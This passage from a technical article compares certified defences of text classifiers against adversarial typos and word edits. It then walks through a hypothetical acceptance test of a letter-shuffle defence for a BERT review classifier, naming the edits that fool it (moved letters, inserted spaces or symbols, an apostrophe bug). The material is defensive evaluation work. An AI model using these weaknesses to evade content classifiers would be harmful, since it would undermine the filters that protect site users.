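| LipsLev | SST-2 | two such edits | 69.7% | 1.8% certified |
| RobEn | SST-2 | one typo in every word, both end letters fixed | 83.1% | 80.7% correct in the worst case |
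| Inner-shuffle encoding | SST-2 | inner shuffles of every word | 93.2% | 93.2% correct in the worst case |
| CERT-ED | IMDB | any change to whole words | 88.3% | median of two words |
| AdaptDel, 95% deletion | IMDB | any change to whole words | 85.3% | average of 4.3 words |

Only the last two methods cover everything the five restrictions exclude. (Splitting a word with a space counts as two edits, because it alters one word and adds another.) But they also cover replacing "beautiful" with "dreadful". A good classifier should change its label when "a beautiful film" becomes "a dreadful film", so it can't have such a guarantee for that review. Neither method was tested on SST-2, where deleting 90% of a twenty-word sentence would leave about two words. Guarantees based on the number of edited words therefore suit long reviews that repeat their opinion, which are also the hardest to attack.

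Both methods also require a lot of computation. They ran the classifier 5,000 times per review, 1,000 times to choose the label and 4,000 to establish the guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduced the number of runs per image from 2,000 to 51. Their method uses a quick check, calibrated on a few hundred ordinary inputs, to decide whether to trust a label. The guarantee is weaker because it only limits the average error rate: the check should approve a label that an attack has flipped on no more than 5% of inputs. The rate can be higher for some kinds of input, and an attacker who writes the whole review can choose the kind.

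The only text experiment classified news articles by topic and tested only added tokens. With one added token, the full method certified 84.7% of articles with correct labels, and the version that needs less computation certified 66.3%. With two, the figures were 75.2% and 43.6%. A shuffle replaces tokens, so this guarantee doesn't cover shuffled reviews.

### An acceptance test

Suppose a tester is deciding whether to accept a defence for a film-review site's BERT classifier. The defence is the sorted lookup table for first-letter shuffles, which masks any word it can't match. The tester has 1,000 labelled reviews that nobody used to build the system. The site and the tester agree on the limits before testing, because it's easy to find reasons to accept a result afterwards. In every search, the attacker may alter one word per review.

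| Test | Limit | Result | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | at most 1 point below the undefended 92.0% | 91.2% | Pass, narrowly: the loss is 0.8 points |
| Random first-letter shuffles of a quarter of the words, ten seeds | within 0.5 points of clean accuracy | 91.1% | Pass: almost no effect |
| Worst first-letter shuffle | equal to clean accuracy | 89.9% | Fail: the encoding should make any loss impossible, so there is a bug |
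| Relaxed rule: first letter may move | at least 75% after a human check | 79.2% | Pass: the loss is within the limit |
| Relaxed rule: one space or symbol added inside a word | at least 75% after a human check | 66.5% | Fail: people can read these words, but the system masks them |
| Other typos: one letter added, dropped or replaced | no lower than the undefended 47.0% | 43.0% | Fail: the defence makes the classifier easier to fool |
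| Wrong corrections in clean reviews | at most 1% of words, with no pair of words causing more than three new errors | 0.4% of words, at most two errors per pair | Pass: the errors are few and scattered |
| Delay | at most 5 milliseconds per review | 1 millisecond | Pass: the table lookup is fast |

The defended system's loss of accuracy on clean reviews is uncertain. It gets 11 reviews wrong that the undefended system gets right, and 3 right that the undefended system gets wrong, a net loss of 8. With so few changed labels, the true loss could be anything from about 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. If the one-point limit is important to the site, the tester needs more reviews.

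The worst-case result would have passed an ordinary limit of, say, 85%. All 13 reviews that changed contain a word such as "isn't". They changed because the tester's shuffle moved the apostrophe, which the encoding treated as a word boundary. The random test didn't reveal the problem because few of its shuffles involved those words.

For the relaxed rules, judges checked a sample of the reviews whose labels changed. Moving the first letter flipped 150 of the 912 correct labels, and judges kept the original label for 80% of their sample. Applying that rate to all 150 gives about 120 real failures and an accuracy of (912 − 120)/1,000 = 79.2%. Adding a space or symbol flipped 260 labels, and judges kept the original label for 95% of their sample, which gives about 247 real failures and an accuracy of 66.5%.

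The site shouldn't average these results, because an attacker can choose the weakest point. It could accept the defence for shuffles alone once the developer has fixed the apostrophe bug, but only if something else stops attackers from using other edits. That is unlikely on a site where anyone can type a review.

The developer could remove symbols inside words and rejoin split words before sorting. For other typos, the system could send unmatched words to a word recogniser instead of masking them. Shuffles of words in the table would still have no effect, because those words never reach the recogniser. Shuffles of words outside the table could then affect the classifier, unless the recogniser also ignored the order of the letters after the first.

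Each repair can cause new errors. A program that rejoins split words might turn "a live recording" into "alive recording", and a recogniser adds delay and sometimes guesses wrong. The tester should therefore repeat all eight tests on new reviews after any change, because the developer has already seen the reviews that failed.
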